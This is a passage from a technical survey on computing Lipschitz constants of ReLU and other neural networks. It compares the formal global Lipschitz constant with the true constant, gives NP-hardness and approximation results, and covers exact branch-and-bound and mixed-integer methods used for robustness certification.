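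The search is therefore finite, but each added hidden unit doubles the number of activation patterns. A network with 16 hidden units has 2¹⁶ = 65,536. Wang and colleagues checked every pattern for a two-layer network of that size in an average of 4.8 seconds per class. With 256 hidden units, the same search would have exceeded their 20-hour limit. Computing the FGL constant exactly is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can avoid this growth in general.

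### One hidden layer as a choice of columns

For a two-layer network with hidden weights W and output weights u, the formal gradient is Wᵀ diag(y) uᵀ, where y is a vector of zeros and ones. The vector diag(y)uᵀ has the entries yᵢuᵢ, and so does diag(u)y. Swapping the two moves the unknown y to the end of the formula. With A = Wᵀ diag(u),

FGL = max ‖Ay‖_q, over all vectors y of zeros and ones.

The matrix A has one column per hidden unit, and each column is the unit's input weights multiplied by its output weight. Multiplying A by y adds up the columns of the units that are on. Computing the FGL constant of a two-layer network therefore means finding the set of columns whose sum has the largest norm.

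Take the network

f(x) = 2·ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂) − ReLU(−2x₁ + 4x₂).

The column for the first unit is 2 × (2, 2) = (4, 4), and the column for the second is −1 × (−2, 4) = (2, −4). There are four possible choices:

| Units on | Ay | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| First only | (4, 4) | 5.66 | 8 |
| Second only | (2, −4) | 4.47 | 6 |
| Both | (6, 0) | 6 | 6 |

The ℓ2-FGL is 6, with both units on. The ℓ∞-FGL is 8, with only the first unit on, because the second would cancel the first unit's effect on x₂. The worst pattern can therefore differ between norms. Each of the four patterns occurs for some input, so L equals the FGL constant in both norms. The product bound is 10.3 for ℓ2 changes and 18 for ℓ∞ changes.

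The reduction also covers the difference between two class scores, where u is the predicted class's output weights minus the rival's. Reversing the sign of u leaves the norm unchanged, so a classifier with ten classes has 45 of these constants, one for each pair. Working with the difference helps when two scores share a component. For example, the separate constants of the scores 10·ReLU(x) and 9·ReLU(x) add to 19, but the constant of their difference is 1.

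### How the product bound loses more

The function |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network with one input and two hidden units. Its hidden weights are 1 and −1, its output weights are both 1, and A has the entries 1 and −1. The sum of the chosen entries is 1, −1 or 0, so the FGL constant is 1, the same as L. The product bound is √2 × √2 = 2, which is larger because the hidden layer moves the two units' inputs in opposite directions, while the output weights have their greatest effect when both units' outputs move in the same direction. Multiplying the norms does not account for this mismatch. The FGL formula takes the norm after multiplying the matrices, so the two contributions cancel when both units are on.

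The product bound also changes when the same function is written with different weights. The network 0.1·ReLU(10x) + ReLU(−x) is still |x|, and A is still (1, −1), so the FGL constant remains 1. But the product of the norms rises to √101 × √1.01 = 10.1.

For ReLU networks, the FGL constant never exceeds the product bound, because multiplying by slopes between 0 and 1 cannot lengthen a vector. Combettes and Pesquet (2019) measured the difference in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*. They drew 1,000 random networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 units, and 3 outputs, and computed the same maximum over zeros and ones in the ℓ2 norm. This maximum was on average 45% of the product bound, and the lowest ratio was 24%. The networks were small and untrained, so these percentages may not carry over to practical networks.

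Combettes and Pesquet also identify that no search is needed when none of the weights are negative. Switching a unit on then never cancels another unit's contribution, so the worst pattern has every unit on, and the constant is the norm of the product of the weight matrices.

### The biases drop out

A second network with one input shows what the FGL constant leaves out:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(b − x).

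The first unit is on when x is above 0, and adds 1 to the slope. The second is on when x is below b, and also adds 1, because its input and output weights are both −1. Both entries of A are therefore 1, so the FGL constant is 2 for every value of b.

The true constant depends on b. If b is 1, both units are on between 0 and 1, the slope there is 2, and L is 2. If b is −1, no input switches both units on. The function is flat between −1 and 0 and has slope 1 elsewhere, so L is 1. If b is 0, the function is x itself, and L is again 1. (Sbihi and colleagues use this last case, shifted along by one, as their own example.)

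The case b = 0 also shows that two networks computing the same function can have different FGL constants. The identity function x has an FGL constant of 1 when written as a single linear layer and 2 when written with two ReLU units.

Sbihi and colleagues propose an upper bound that takes the biases into account. It allows only combinations of slopes that the units could have at the same input. For b = −1 this gives the correct value of 1. For b = 0 it still gives 2, because both units are at their kinks when x = 0, so each slope may be anything from 0 to 1. The kinks no longer coincide if the bias changes even slightly.

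For ReLU networks, the FGL constant is the largest value that L can take for the given weight matrices, over all choices of biases. To show this, we start from the pattern that gives the maximum. Going through the layers in order, we set each bias so that at x = 0 the value entering the unit is 1 if the pattern has the unit on and −1 if it has the unit off. The pattern then occurs at x = 0 and throughout a small region around it, so L is at least the FGL constant, and the earlier proof shows that it cannot be more. Any method that guarantees a smaller bound must therefore use information about the biases, as Wang and colleagues remark.

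### Origin of the name

Several papers used the quantity before Wang and colleagues named it in 2022. Among those they list, *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) replaced the supremum over inputs with a maximum over slopes in [0, 1], for ℓ2 changes. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) constructed certificates for networks with one hidden layer. The list also includes work by Latorre and colleagues and a 2019 paper by Fazlyab and colleagues, which developed the LipSDP method for ℓ2 changes. Wang and colleagues do not cite Combettes and Pesquet, who wrote down the same maximum in 2019.

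*Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification* (2023) later adopted the name, as did He and Xiao (2025) in *HiQ-Lip*, which proposes using quantum hardware to search for the worst pattern.

Many papers still write "the Lipschitz constant" when their method targets the FGL constant. Latorre and colleagues, for instance, construct a sequence of increasingly tight upper bounds and prove that it converges. Its limit is the maximum over free slopes, so even with unlimited computing time, their method would yield the FGL constant rather than L.

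### Why a close value matters

Overestimating the constant shrinks every certified radius in proportion. Wang and colleagues checked every activation pattern of their MNIST digit classifier with 16 hidden units and found an ℓ∞-FGL of 175.24 for the score of one digit. The product bound was 578.54, 3.3 times as large. If the constants for a score difference had the same ratio, a certified radius of 0.1 from the FGL constant would shrink to 0.03 with the product bound.

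Using a larger constant for the same network can reduce certified accuracy by a much larger factor than it reduces the certified radii. Suppose the FGL constant gives certified radii between 0.1 and 0.2 for all test images, and the required radius is 0.1. With a constant 3.3 times larger, the radii lie between 0.03 and 0.06, and certified accuracy drops from 100% to zero.

Overestimates also cause problems in training. If a training method forces an upper bound below 10 and the bound is 3.3 times too large, the FGL constant has to be below about 3, even if the task needs a steeper function. Wang and colleagues warn that this can reduce accuracy significantly.

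An exact value is useful even when it is available only for small networks. A bound of 578.54 could mean that the network is very sensitive or that the method is loose, and only a comparison with the exact value can show which. Jordan and Dimakis likewise argue for computing L exactly, as a reference for evaluating faster methods.

For larger networks, the practical aim is an upper bound within a known factor of the FGL constant. If the bound is never more than 25% above the constant, every radius computed from it is at least 80% of the radius the constant would give. Taking the largest norm over only some of the patterns does not guarantee an upper bound, because the result may be less than L.

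## How far can the formal constant lie above the true one?

The FGL constant exceeds the true constant L when no input produces the combination of slopes that gives the largest formal gradient. The two are equal in networks where every combination occurs for some input, but L can be zero while the FGL constant is a million.

### When the two constants are equal

For a two-layer ReLU network with hidden weights W and biases b, L equals the FGL constant if the rows of W are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. This holds for any b.

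The proof that L reaches the FGL constant for some biases works by choosing biases that make the worst activation pattern occur. Here the biases are fixed, so we choose the input instead. Let z have a 1 for each hidden unit that is on in the worst pattern and a −1 for each unit that is off. Because the rows of W are independent, some input x satisfies Wx = z − b. The hidden units then receive the values in z, so the worst pattern occurs at x and in a small ball around it, and L equals the FGL constant.

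The rows can be independent only if there are at most as many hidden units as inputs. In that case, random weights give independent rows with probability 1, and training is unlikely to make them exactly dependent. The digit classifier of Wang and colleagues, with 784 inputs and 16 hidden units, should therefore have no gap. This matches their measurements, in which the largest gradient norm among 200,000 random inputs was 175.24, the same as the FGL constant.

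When a layer has more units than inputs, many activation patterns may never occur. A unit with two inputs switches on or off along a line, and ten lines cut the plane into at most 56 regions, so a layer of ten such units has at most 56 of its 1,024 patterns. The formal and true constants can still be equal if the pattern that gives the formal constant is among those that occur. In ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is |x|, the two units are never on together, but the largest slope, 1, occurs when only one is on.

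The argument can also fail if the inputs have to stay within a box, as pixel values do. An example is

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x₁).

The rows (1, 1) and (−1, 0) are linearly independent. Both units are on at (0, 2), where the gradient is (2, 1), so L and the FGL constant are both 2.24 for ℓ2 changes. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are brightness values between 0 and 1. Then the first unit is on only when x₁ is above 0.5, and the second only when x₁ is below 0.5, so they are never on together. The largest remaining gradient is (1, 1), with length 1.41. A certificate that covers only valid images could use this smaller constant, and its radius would be 58% larger.

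### Dead units in deeper networks

A second hidden layer receives its inputs from ReLU units, whose outputs are never negative. This has the same effect as a box, even when the network itself accepts any input. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give an example with one unit per layer:

y = ReLU(1000x), followed by z = ReLU(−1000y).

Since y is never negative, −1000y is never positive, so z is 0 for every x and L is 0. The formal calculation allows both units to be on at once, which gives a slope of 1000 × (−1000) and an FGL constant of 10⁶. Each weight matrix here is a single non-zero number, so its only row is linearly independent. Linearly independent rows in every layer therefore don't guarantee that the FGL constant equals L in a network with two hidden layers.

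The second unit is "dead", meaning the value entering it lies in the flat part of the ReLU for all inputs. Training without a penalty on the weights never updates a dead unit, because changing its weights slightly has no effect on the output. The weight of −1000 therefore stays in the network and inflates the FGL constant. Deleting the unit would fix this without changing the function, but someone would first have to prove that no input can activate it.

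Such a proof can make an enormous difference to the constant. Kuang and colleagues also describe a unit that responds only when an earlier value v lies in a chosen interval. For the interval from 2 to 3, it is

10⁶ × ReLU(1 − ReLU(v − 2)).

This expression equals 10⁶ while v is below 2, falls to 0 as v rises from 2 to 3, and stays at 0 after that. It is constant if v never enters the interval between 2 and 3, but has a slope of magnitude 10⁶ there if v does. Finding L can therefore depend on knowing exactly which values an earlier unit can take.

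### How biases alone can open a gap

A single hidden layer can also have a large gap if it has more units than inputs. Kuang and colleagues prove that changing only the biases can move L from 0 to a value proportional to the number of units. Their ReLU construction has one input and an even number n of hidden units, with alternating signs:

f(x) = −ReLU(x + b₁) + ReLU(x + b₂) − ⋯ − ReLU(x + bₙ₋₁) + ReLU(x + bₙ).

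If every bias is 1, the terms cancel in pairs, so f is zero everywhere and L is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the units with a minus sign switch on at x = −1 and the others at x = 1. Between these points the slope is −n/2, so L is n/2.

The theorem compares L with the product bound, which is √n × √n = n in both cases. The FGL constant is n/2 in both, because the worst pattern turns on all the units of one sign and none of the other. With 100 units, the FGL constant is 50, while L is either 0 or 50.

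In the case with L = 0, a small change to the biases can remove the gap between L and the FGL constant. Lowering every second bias from 1 to 0.999 creates an interval 0.001 wide in which the slope is −50, which raises L to 50. Other biases give a gap that survives small changes. If the biases are 100, 99, 98 and so on down to 1, the units switch on one at a time as x increases. The slope then alternates between −1 and 0, so L is 1 while the FGL constant is still 50.

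For tanh units, Kuang and colleagues use m pairs with the combined output

f(x) = m × (tanh(x) − tanh(x + t)).

The FGL constant is m for every shift t. L is 0 at t = 0, where the two curves cancel, and at least 0.58m at t = 1. L approaches m as t grows and the steep parts of the curves move apart. Because tanh is smooth, a tiny shift produces only a tiny L, unlike in the ReLU example.

Sine units behave differently because their slopes can be negative. A sum of 2m terms of the form sin(x + bᵢ) has an FGL constant of 2m. If all the biases are zero, every term is steepest at the same inputs and L is also 2m. If the biases are π, 2π, …, 2mπ, the terms cancel in pairs and L is 0.

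For sine units there is a way to make the weights reflect such cancellation. By a standard trigonometric identity,

w₁ sin(x + b₁) + w₂ sin(x + b₂) = A cos x + B sin x,

where A = w₁ sin b₁ + w₂ sin b₂ and B = w₁ cos b₁ + w₂ cos b₂. When the two terms on the left cancel, A and B are both zero, so a bound computed from A and B is zero too. Kuang and colleagues build networks from such cosine and sine pairs for this reason. ReLU has no comparably simple identity.

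Gaps in successive layers can multiply. Let g be the ReLU function with biases from 100 down to 1. Applying g three times in a row gives a network with three hidden layers of 100 units each. Its L is at most 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, but its FGL constant is 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000. The factors multiply exactly because a single number passes from one copy of g to the next. In an ordinary wide network, the change that one layer amplifies most need not produce the change that the next layer amplifies most, so the total gap may be smaller than the product of the layers' gaps.

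### The smallest and largest L for given weights

With the weights fixed, a ReLU network's true Lipschitz constant is smallest when every bias is zero, and the FGL constant is the largest value it can reach under any choice of biases. The zero-bias minimum follows from Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), who note in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* that adding biases to a zero-bias ReLU network never lowers its Lipschitz constant.

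To see why, we can replace f(x) with f(tx)/t, where t is positive. The Lipschitz constant stays the same, because scaling the input by t multiplies the slopes by t, and dividing the output by t cancels this. The new function is the same network with every bias divided by t. As t grows, the biases approach zero and the function approaches the zero-bias network, whose constant therefore cannot exceed L.

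For fixed weight matrices, the true constant L is at least L₀, its value when all biases are zero, and at most the FGL constant. L reaches each bound for some choice of biases. In the two-layer case with independent rows, the two bounds are equal. In the alternating ReLU example, L₀ is 0, so L can range from 0 (no sensitivity to the input) to n/2, depending on the biases.

Dirksen and colleagues estimate L for networks with random weights. They use a version of He initialisation, a common way of choosing weights before training, scaled so that each hidden layer preserves the length of a vector on average. Take d inputs and H hidden layers of N units each. With zero biases and sufficiently wide layers, the ℓ2 constant is very likely to be within a fixed factor of

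√(d ln(eH)).

This hardly grows with depth, only doubling from 1 hidden layer to 20. With random biases drawn from a fixed Gaussian distribution, the upper estimate is proportional to √d × (√H + √ln N). An earlier paper, *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023), gave an upper bound that grew exponentially with depth.

The FGL constant of these networks does grow exponentially with depth. If every unit is on, the formal gradient is the product of all the weight matrices. He initialisation makes the weights large enough to compensate for the half of the squared length that ReLU units typically discard. With every unit on, nothing is discarded, so each hidden layer lengthens the gradient by a factor of about √2, and the formal gradient has length about 2^(H/2) × √d. For 20 hidden layers that is 1,024√d, while the formula for L₀ gives 2√d, up to the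 fixed factor.

The product bound grows even faster. Each extra layer multiplies it by about 2.83, the spectral norm of a large square matrix in these networks, whereas a typical actual gradient keeps the same length from layer to layer.

Extra width also raises the FGL constant relative to L. For one hidden layer, L is proportional to √d at any width, as the 2023 paper had already shown. The formal gradient can be made large by choosing any direction and switching on only the units whose columns of A have a positive component along it. Their contributions then add up instead of cancelling, and the sum has a length of about 0.45√N. When the units far outnumber the inputs, the ratio of the FGL constant to L therefore grows at least in proportion to √(N/d).

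These estimates have limited relevance to networks in use. The zero-bias result requires N to be at least of order d × H⁶ × ln(eH). For 784 inputs and 10 hidden layers, that is about 2.6 billion units per layer if the unspecified constant is 1. The weights are also untrained. *Width Independent Bounds for the Local Lipschitz Constant of Deep Neural Networks* (Evangelidis and Krahmer, 2026) extends a related result to "lazy" training, in which the weights stay close to their starting values. For smooth activation functions, it proves that the local Lipschitz constant does not increase with width before or during such training.

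Ordinary training can change the constant considerably. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) reports results for networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST1D, a version of the digits task with 40 inputs. The largest gradient norm on the training data grew 63-fold during training for a network with 256 hidden units and 40-fold for one with 65,536.

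### Measuring the gap in trained networks

L and the FGL constant are both out of reach for most trained deep networks, so researchers compare a computed upper bound with the largest gradient norm among sampled inputs. Three things can push these figures apart, and the total ratio is the product of their effects:

bound / sample = (bound / FGL) × (FGL / L) × (L / sample).

The ratio of the bound to the FGL constant measures how loose the bounding method is. Many methods solve a relaxation, an easier problem that allows more solutions than the original, so its maximum can exceed the FGL constant. The ratio of the FGL constant to L measures the effect of activation patterns that no input produces. The ratio of L to the sampled value measures how much steeper the network is at inputs that the sample missed.

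For the classifier with 16 hidden units, Wang and colleagues' relaxation gave a bound of 185.18. The sampled gradient equalled the FGL constant, so the whole 6% difference between the bound and the sampled value comes from the relaxation. With 256 hidden units, the bound was 425.04 and the sampled value 306.98. This network has fewer units than inputs, so its rows are almost certainly independent and impossible patterns don't affect the result. The ratio of 1.38 must therefore come from the relaxation and the inputs that sampling missed, but the figures don't show how much each contributes.

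On a network with eight weight matrices and 64 units in each hidden layer, the bound was 8,327.2 and the sampled value 1,130.6. All three effects may be present here. Since the FGL constant is at most the bound and L is at least the sampled value, the FGL constant is at most 7.4 times L for this network. This gap is much smaller than those in the constructed examples, but the true factor could be anywhere between 1 and 7.4.

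Khromov and Singh studied much larger networks, comparing the product bound, which is an upper bound, with the largest gradient norm over training inputs, which is a lower bound. For ResNet-50, on 200,000 photographs from ImageNet, the two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. Even before training, the product bound was around 10²⁷.

This doesn't show that the FGL constant of ResNet-50 is far above L. The product bound is larger than the FGL constant, possibly by most of those 40 orders of magnitude, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap lies between the FGL constant and L. Training also doesn't always increase the ratio of the product bound to the sampled gradient. In the MNIST1D experiments, the product bound grew 66-fold for the narrower network, almost the same as the sampled gradient, so the ratio stayed nearly constant. For the wider network, the product bound grew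 only 10-fold, and the ratio fell to about a quarter of its starting value.

Khromov and Singh also checked whether their samples had missed inputs where the network is steeper. For ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, they took the 1,000 training images with the largest gradients and computed gradients at a million blends of these images. The gradient norms increased by less than a factor of two. In tests on another dataset, adversarially altered images raised the sampled maximum only slightly.

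In a two-dimensional example, the whole input region could be sampled densely. A classifier was trained on three overlapping classes in a square with sides of length 10. The largest gradient norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 over a million points spread across the square, while the product bound was 389.1. The training points gave a value within 6% of the largest found because the function changed fastest near the boundaries between classes, and some training points lay there.

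Khromov and Singh conclude from these results that the sampled value is much closer than the product bound to the effective Lipschitz constant, their term for the largest gradient norm on and around the data. Their evidence supports this, but the effective constant is local. ResNet's input space has 150,528 dimensions, and blends of photographs lie in a small part of it, so L may be much larger than the sampled values.

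## Why is the exact value hard to compute?

The exhaustive search took Wang and colleagues 4.8 seconds per class for 16 hidden units. Each additional unit doubles the number of activation patterns, so the same search would take 3.6 days per class for 32 units and about 43 million years for 64. A computer a thousand times faster would handle only ten more units in the same time.

### What NP-hardness means

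An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is the FGL constant at least 50?" is in NP because a suitable activation pattern proves a "yes". A computer can check a given pattern by multiplying a few matrices, but finding a suitable one may take far longer.

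A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe that none exists (P ≠ NP). NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so the exact constant can still be easy to compute for some networks, such as those without negative weights.

The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is to translate a known NP-hard problem into it. One such problem, Max-Cut, asks how to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. To turn a graph into a two-layer network, we create one input for each edge and one hidden unit for each vertex. An edge's input enters the unit at one end with weight 1 and the unit at the other end with weight −1. All output weights are 1 and all biases are zero. For a triangle, this gives

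f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₃) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₃ − x₂).

Each coordinate of the formal gradient corresponds to one edge. It is 1 or −1 if exactly one end of the edge is on, and 0 otherwise. The gradient's ℓ1 norm is the number of edges between on and off vertices, and its ℓ2 norm is the square root of that number. So the ℓ∞-FGL equals the size of the largest cut, and the ℓ2-FGL equals its square root. In a triangle, at most two edges can be cut, so the constants are 2 and √2 ≈ 1.41.

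The true constant L of these networks is just as hard to compute, because the worst pattern always occurs. Give each edge in the largest cut an input of 1 or −1, with the sign that makes its contribution positive at the "on" end, and give all other edges an input of 0. Each "on" unit then receives a positive value and each "off" unit a negative one. (Every vertex that has edges has at least one in the cut, since otherwise moving it to the other group would enlarge the cut.)

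Virmaux and Scaman had already proved NP-hardness for the ℓ2 case in 2018. Wang and colleagues cite their theorem as a result about the FGL constant, while Jordan and Dimakis cite it as a result about L. The Max-Cut networks show that computing either constant is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer.

### The cut-norm proof for ℓ∞ changes

Wang and colleagues prove hardness for ℓ∞ changes differently, starting from the cut norm of a matrix M. Each choice of a set of rows and a set of columns gives a sum, the total of the entries where they cross, and the cut norm is the largest absolute value among these sums. Noga Alon and Assaf Naor proved in 2004 that computing it is MAXSNP-hard. This is stronger than NP-hardness because, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the cut norm to within a certain fixed percentage.

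The proof builds a two-layer network whose ℓ∞-FGL is exactly twice the cut norm of M:

1. Add one row to the bottom of M, containing the sum of each column. Call the result B.
2. Use Bᵀ as the hidden weights and set every output weight to 1. The columns of B are then the contributions of the hidden units to the gradient, so the FGL constant is the maximum of ‖By‖₁ over all vectors y of zeros and ones.
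3. Fix y, which amounts to choosing a set of columns of M. Add up the chosen entries in each row. Let P be the total of the positive row sums and N the total size of the negative ones.
4. With these columns, the best choice of rows for the cut norm is either all the rows with positive sums or all those with negative sums. The largest absolute value is therefore the larger of P and N.
5. The rows of M contribute P + N to ‖By‖₁, and the added row contributes |P − N|. The total, P + N + |P − N|, is twice the larger of P and N.

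Because this holds for every choice of columns, the maximum of ‖By‖₁ is twice the cut norm. An algorithm that computes the FGL constant could therefore be used to compute cut norms too. Doubling leaves relative errors unchanged, so approximating the ℓ∞-FGL to within a small enough percentage is also hard.

For a small check, take the matrix M with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each single entry has absolute value 1, and any larger selection of rows and columns gives a sum of 0, 1 or −1, so the cut norm is 1. Both column sums are zero, so the third input has no effect and the network is

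f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = |x₁ − x₂|.

Turning on one unit gives a gradient of (1, −1) or (−1, 1), each with ℓ1 norm 2, and turning on both gives a zero gradient, so the FGL constant is 2, as the proof requires.

The definition of the cut norm in Wang and colleagues' proof omits the absolute value, and without it the equality can fail. If M is the single number −1, the printed formula gives 0, since selecting nothing is optimal, but the corresponding network, ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), has an FGL constant of 2. With the absolute value restored, the cut norm is 1 and the equality holds, so the theorem is unaffected.

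### How closely can an algorithm approximate the two-layer constant?

An approximation algorithm with ratio α returns a number between the FGL constant and α times that constant. For two-layer networks, polynomial-time algorithms with a fixed ratio exist for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes (the next section describes them). Wang and colleagues cite theorems that limit how small the ratio can be.

These theorems concern the ∞→q norm of a matrix A, which is the largest value of ‖Ay‖_q when each entry of y is 1 or −1. The FGL constant has the same formula, except that the entries of y are 0 or 1. We can write the norm as the FGL constant of a network with two hidden units for each column a of A. One unit has input weights a, the other has −a, and both have output weight 1. Together they compute |a·x|, and switching on one of them adds either a or −a to the gradient. The network's FGL constant is therefore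 the ∞→q norm of A, so any limit on approximating the norm also applies to the FGL constant.

For ℓ2 changes the limit is √(π/2), about 1.25. Briët, Regev and Saket proved in 2017 that achieving a smaller ratio is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve one unless P = NP. For ℓ∞ changes the limit is Grothendieck's constant, a number from functional analysis. Its exact value is unknown, but it is below 1.783. This limit also depends on the unique games conjecture, an unproven claim that a certain labelling problem is NP-hard to approximate, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. If the conjecture is false, a ratio below Grothendieck's constant may be possible, but MAXSNP-hardness still rules out ratios arbitrarily close to 1.

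When p is between 1 and 2, the dual exponent q is above 2, and under standard assumptions no polynomial-time algorithm achieves any fixed approximation ratio. The best possible ratio grows almost as fast as a power of the matrix's size. A larger q gives more weight to the largest coordinates of the gradient. One coordinate of 10 counts as much as 100 coordinates of 1 when q = 2, and as much as 10,000 when q = 4. The maximum can then depend on a rare pattern in which many units' contributions add up in a few coordinates.

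The exact FGL constant is not hard to compute when p = 1, although Wang and colleagues describe the difficulty as applying to p below 2 in general. When p = 1, the gradient's norm is the largest absolute value among its coordinates. For each coordinate, we can add up the positive entries and the negative entries separately, switching on only the corresponding units each time, and keep the total with the larger absolute value. The largest of these absolute values over all coordinates is the exact FGL constant.

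### Approximating the true constant

L is much harder to approximate for deeper networks with biases. Jordan and Dimakis prove this by starting from the problem of finding a graph's largest independent set, which is the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. They translate the graph into a network with two hidden layers.

The network has one input xᵢ for each vertex i. The first hidden layer clips each input to the range from −1 to 1, using

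ψ(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1.

The second hidden layer has one unit for each vertex. If vertex i has kᵢ neighbours, its unit receives

ψ(xᵢ) − (sum of ψ(xⱼ) over all neighbours j) − (kᵢ + 1 − ε),

where ε is a small positive number. The terms before the last bracket can add up to at most kᵢ + 1, so the unit is on only if xᵢ is close to 1 or above it and every neighbour's input is close to −1 or below it. Two neighbouring units can never be on together, since each would need the other's input to be low. The output adds up the units after dividing each by kᵢ + 1, so an active unit adds at most 1 to the gradient's ℓ1 norm. At suitable inputs every active unit adds exactly 1, which makes L for ℓ∞ changes equal to the size of the largest independent set.

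That size is among the hardest quantities to approximate. Jordan and Dimakis assume the exponential time hypothesis, which states that solving 3SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate L within a ratio of d^(1−c) for any constant c above 0, where d is the number of inputs. For example, none can guarantee a ratio of d^0.99. In the networks built from graphs, L is always between 1 and d, so always answering d achieves a ratio of d. A slightly modified network gives the same result for ℓ1 changes.

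This result is consistent with the fixed ratios for the two-layer FGL constant. Suppose the graph has 100 vertices and every pair is joined by an edge. Only one second-layer unit can be on at a time, so L is 1. The formal calculation allows all 100 to be on together, and the FGL constant is 98. If the graph has no edges, L and the FGL constant are both 100. The FGL constant is almost the same for the two graphs, even though L differs by a factor of 100. L is hard to approximate here because it is hard to find out which units can be on together, and the FGL constant does not depend on that.

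The fixed ratios also apply only to networks with one hidden layer, and these networks have two. Even with one hidden layer, a close approximation to the FGL constant may not be close to L. In the earlier example with 100 units of alternating sign, the FGL constant is 50 for any biases, but L can be 0.

Certification needs an upper bound on L, and a proof that L is at most some number k has to cover every input. A single input with a steep enough gradient proves a lower bound, and anyone can check it quickly. Jordan and Dimakis note that deciding whether L is at most k is coNP-complete, so some networks have no short proof of that upper bound unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

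### Exact methods based on optimisation

Despite these results, exact answers are still possible for particular networks. Jordan and Dimakis developed LipMIP, which computes the exact constant over a bounded input region for changes measured in the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm. It expresses the calculation of both the output and the gradient as a mixed-integer program, in which each ReLU has a variable a that equals 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off.

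The gradient calculation multiplies values by these variables, but a mixed-integer linear program cannot contain products of variables. LipMIP replaces each product y = a·z with four inequalities. If z is known to lie between l and u, where l ≤ 0 ≤ u, they are

z − u(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ z − l(1 − a) and la ≤ y ≤ ua.

When a is 1, the first pair forces y to equal z, and when a is 0, the second pair forces y to equal 0. The method needs the bounds l and u in advance, so the input region must be bounded. A standard solver can then find the maximum, and it still returns a valid upper bound if stopped early.

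Sbihi and colleagues' 2024 reformulation uses whole-number variables and quadratic constraints, which can include products of variables directly. Its maximum is L except in degenerate networks. In 2020, Tong Chen and co-workers proposed an approach based on polynomial equations and inequalities. If z is the value entering a ReLU and s is its slope, the conditions s(s − 1) = 0 and (s − ½)z ≥ 0 force s to be 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. These conditions tie the slopes to the input, which Latorre and colleagues' polynomial method does not do.

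Chen and co-workers bound the resulting maximum with Lasserre's hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly large semidefinite programs (SDPs). An SDP is a convex optimisation problem over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, and a computer can solve it to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time. On a bounded region, the bounds converge to the exact maximum, but the programs quickly become too large to solve in practice.

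An SDP bound can also be exact without any such sequence. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) derives a test that can confirm when its upper bound on the local constant at a chosen input is exact. Its SDPs are intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so the method first replaces the network with a smaller one that computes the same function near that input.

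### Exact methods that divide the input space

*LipBaB* computes the constant for any ℓp norm by branch and bound, a method that repeatedly splits a problem and discards the parts that cannot contain the maximum. It can be followed by hand on an earlier example,

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−1 − x),

which has L = 1 and an FGL constant of 2. At the start, both units are undecided. Each adds between 0 and 1 to the slope, which gives an upper bound of 2.

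The algorithm then splits the inputs at x = 0, where the first unit switches. For positive x, the first unit is on. The second unit is on only when x is below −1, so it must be off. This rules out the pattern with both units on and makes the slope exactly 1. For negative x, the first unit is off and the second is undecided, so the slope is at most 1. The largest slope found now equals the largest remaining upper bound, so the algorithm stops with the answer 1 without splitting the negative inputs.

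In larger networks, the algorithm always splits the region with the highest upper bound and uses linear programming to check which units can still switch within each part. The number of regions can grow exponentially. On a network with three hidden layers of 30 units, the first upper bound for ℓ2 changes was 139.8. After 19 seconds the algorithm had lowered the bound to 30.7, which was guaranteed to be within a factor of two of the exact value, and after 79 seconds it found the exact value, 19.5. Rounding can occasionally cause the linear-programming solver to accept an impossible pattern, and the reported value may then be too high.

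*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extended the method from ReLU networks to any network made of continuous, piecewise linear parts, including networks with MaxMin units, which sort their values in pairs. Its tests covered the whole input space, so they computed L itself, with changes measured in the ℓ2 norm. The table compares run times for ReLU networks.

| Source | Layer sizes, from input to output | Hidden units | Input region | Time |
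|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan and Dimakis | 784, 20, 20, 20, 2 | 60 | ℓ∞ balls of size 0.1 | 69 seconds on average |
| Jordan and Dimakis | 10, 20, 30, 20, 2 | 70 | unit cube | 39 seconds on average |
| *LipBaB* | 10, 30, 30, 30, 3 | 90 | each input from 0 to 0.1 | 79 seconds |
| Splittgerber | 9, 16, 16, 1 | 32 | all inputs | 21 seconds |
| Splittgerber | 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | 44 | all inputs | 10.9 hours |
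| Splittgerber | 11, 24, 24, 1 | 48 | all inputs | unfinished after 12 hours |

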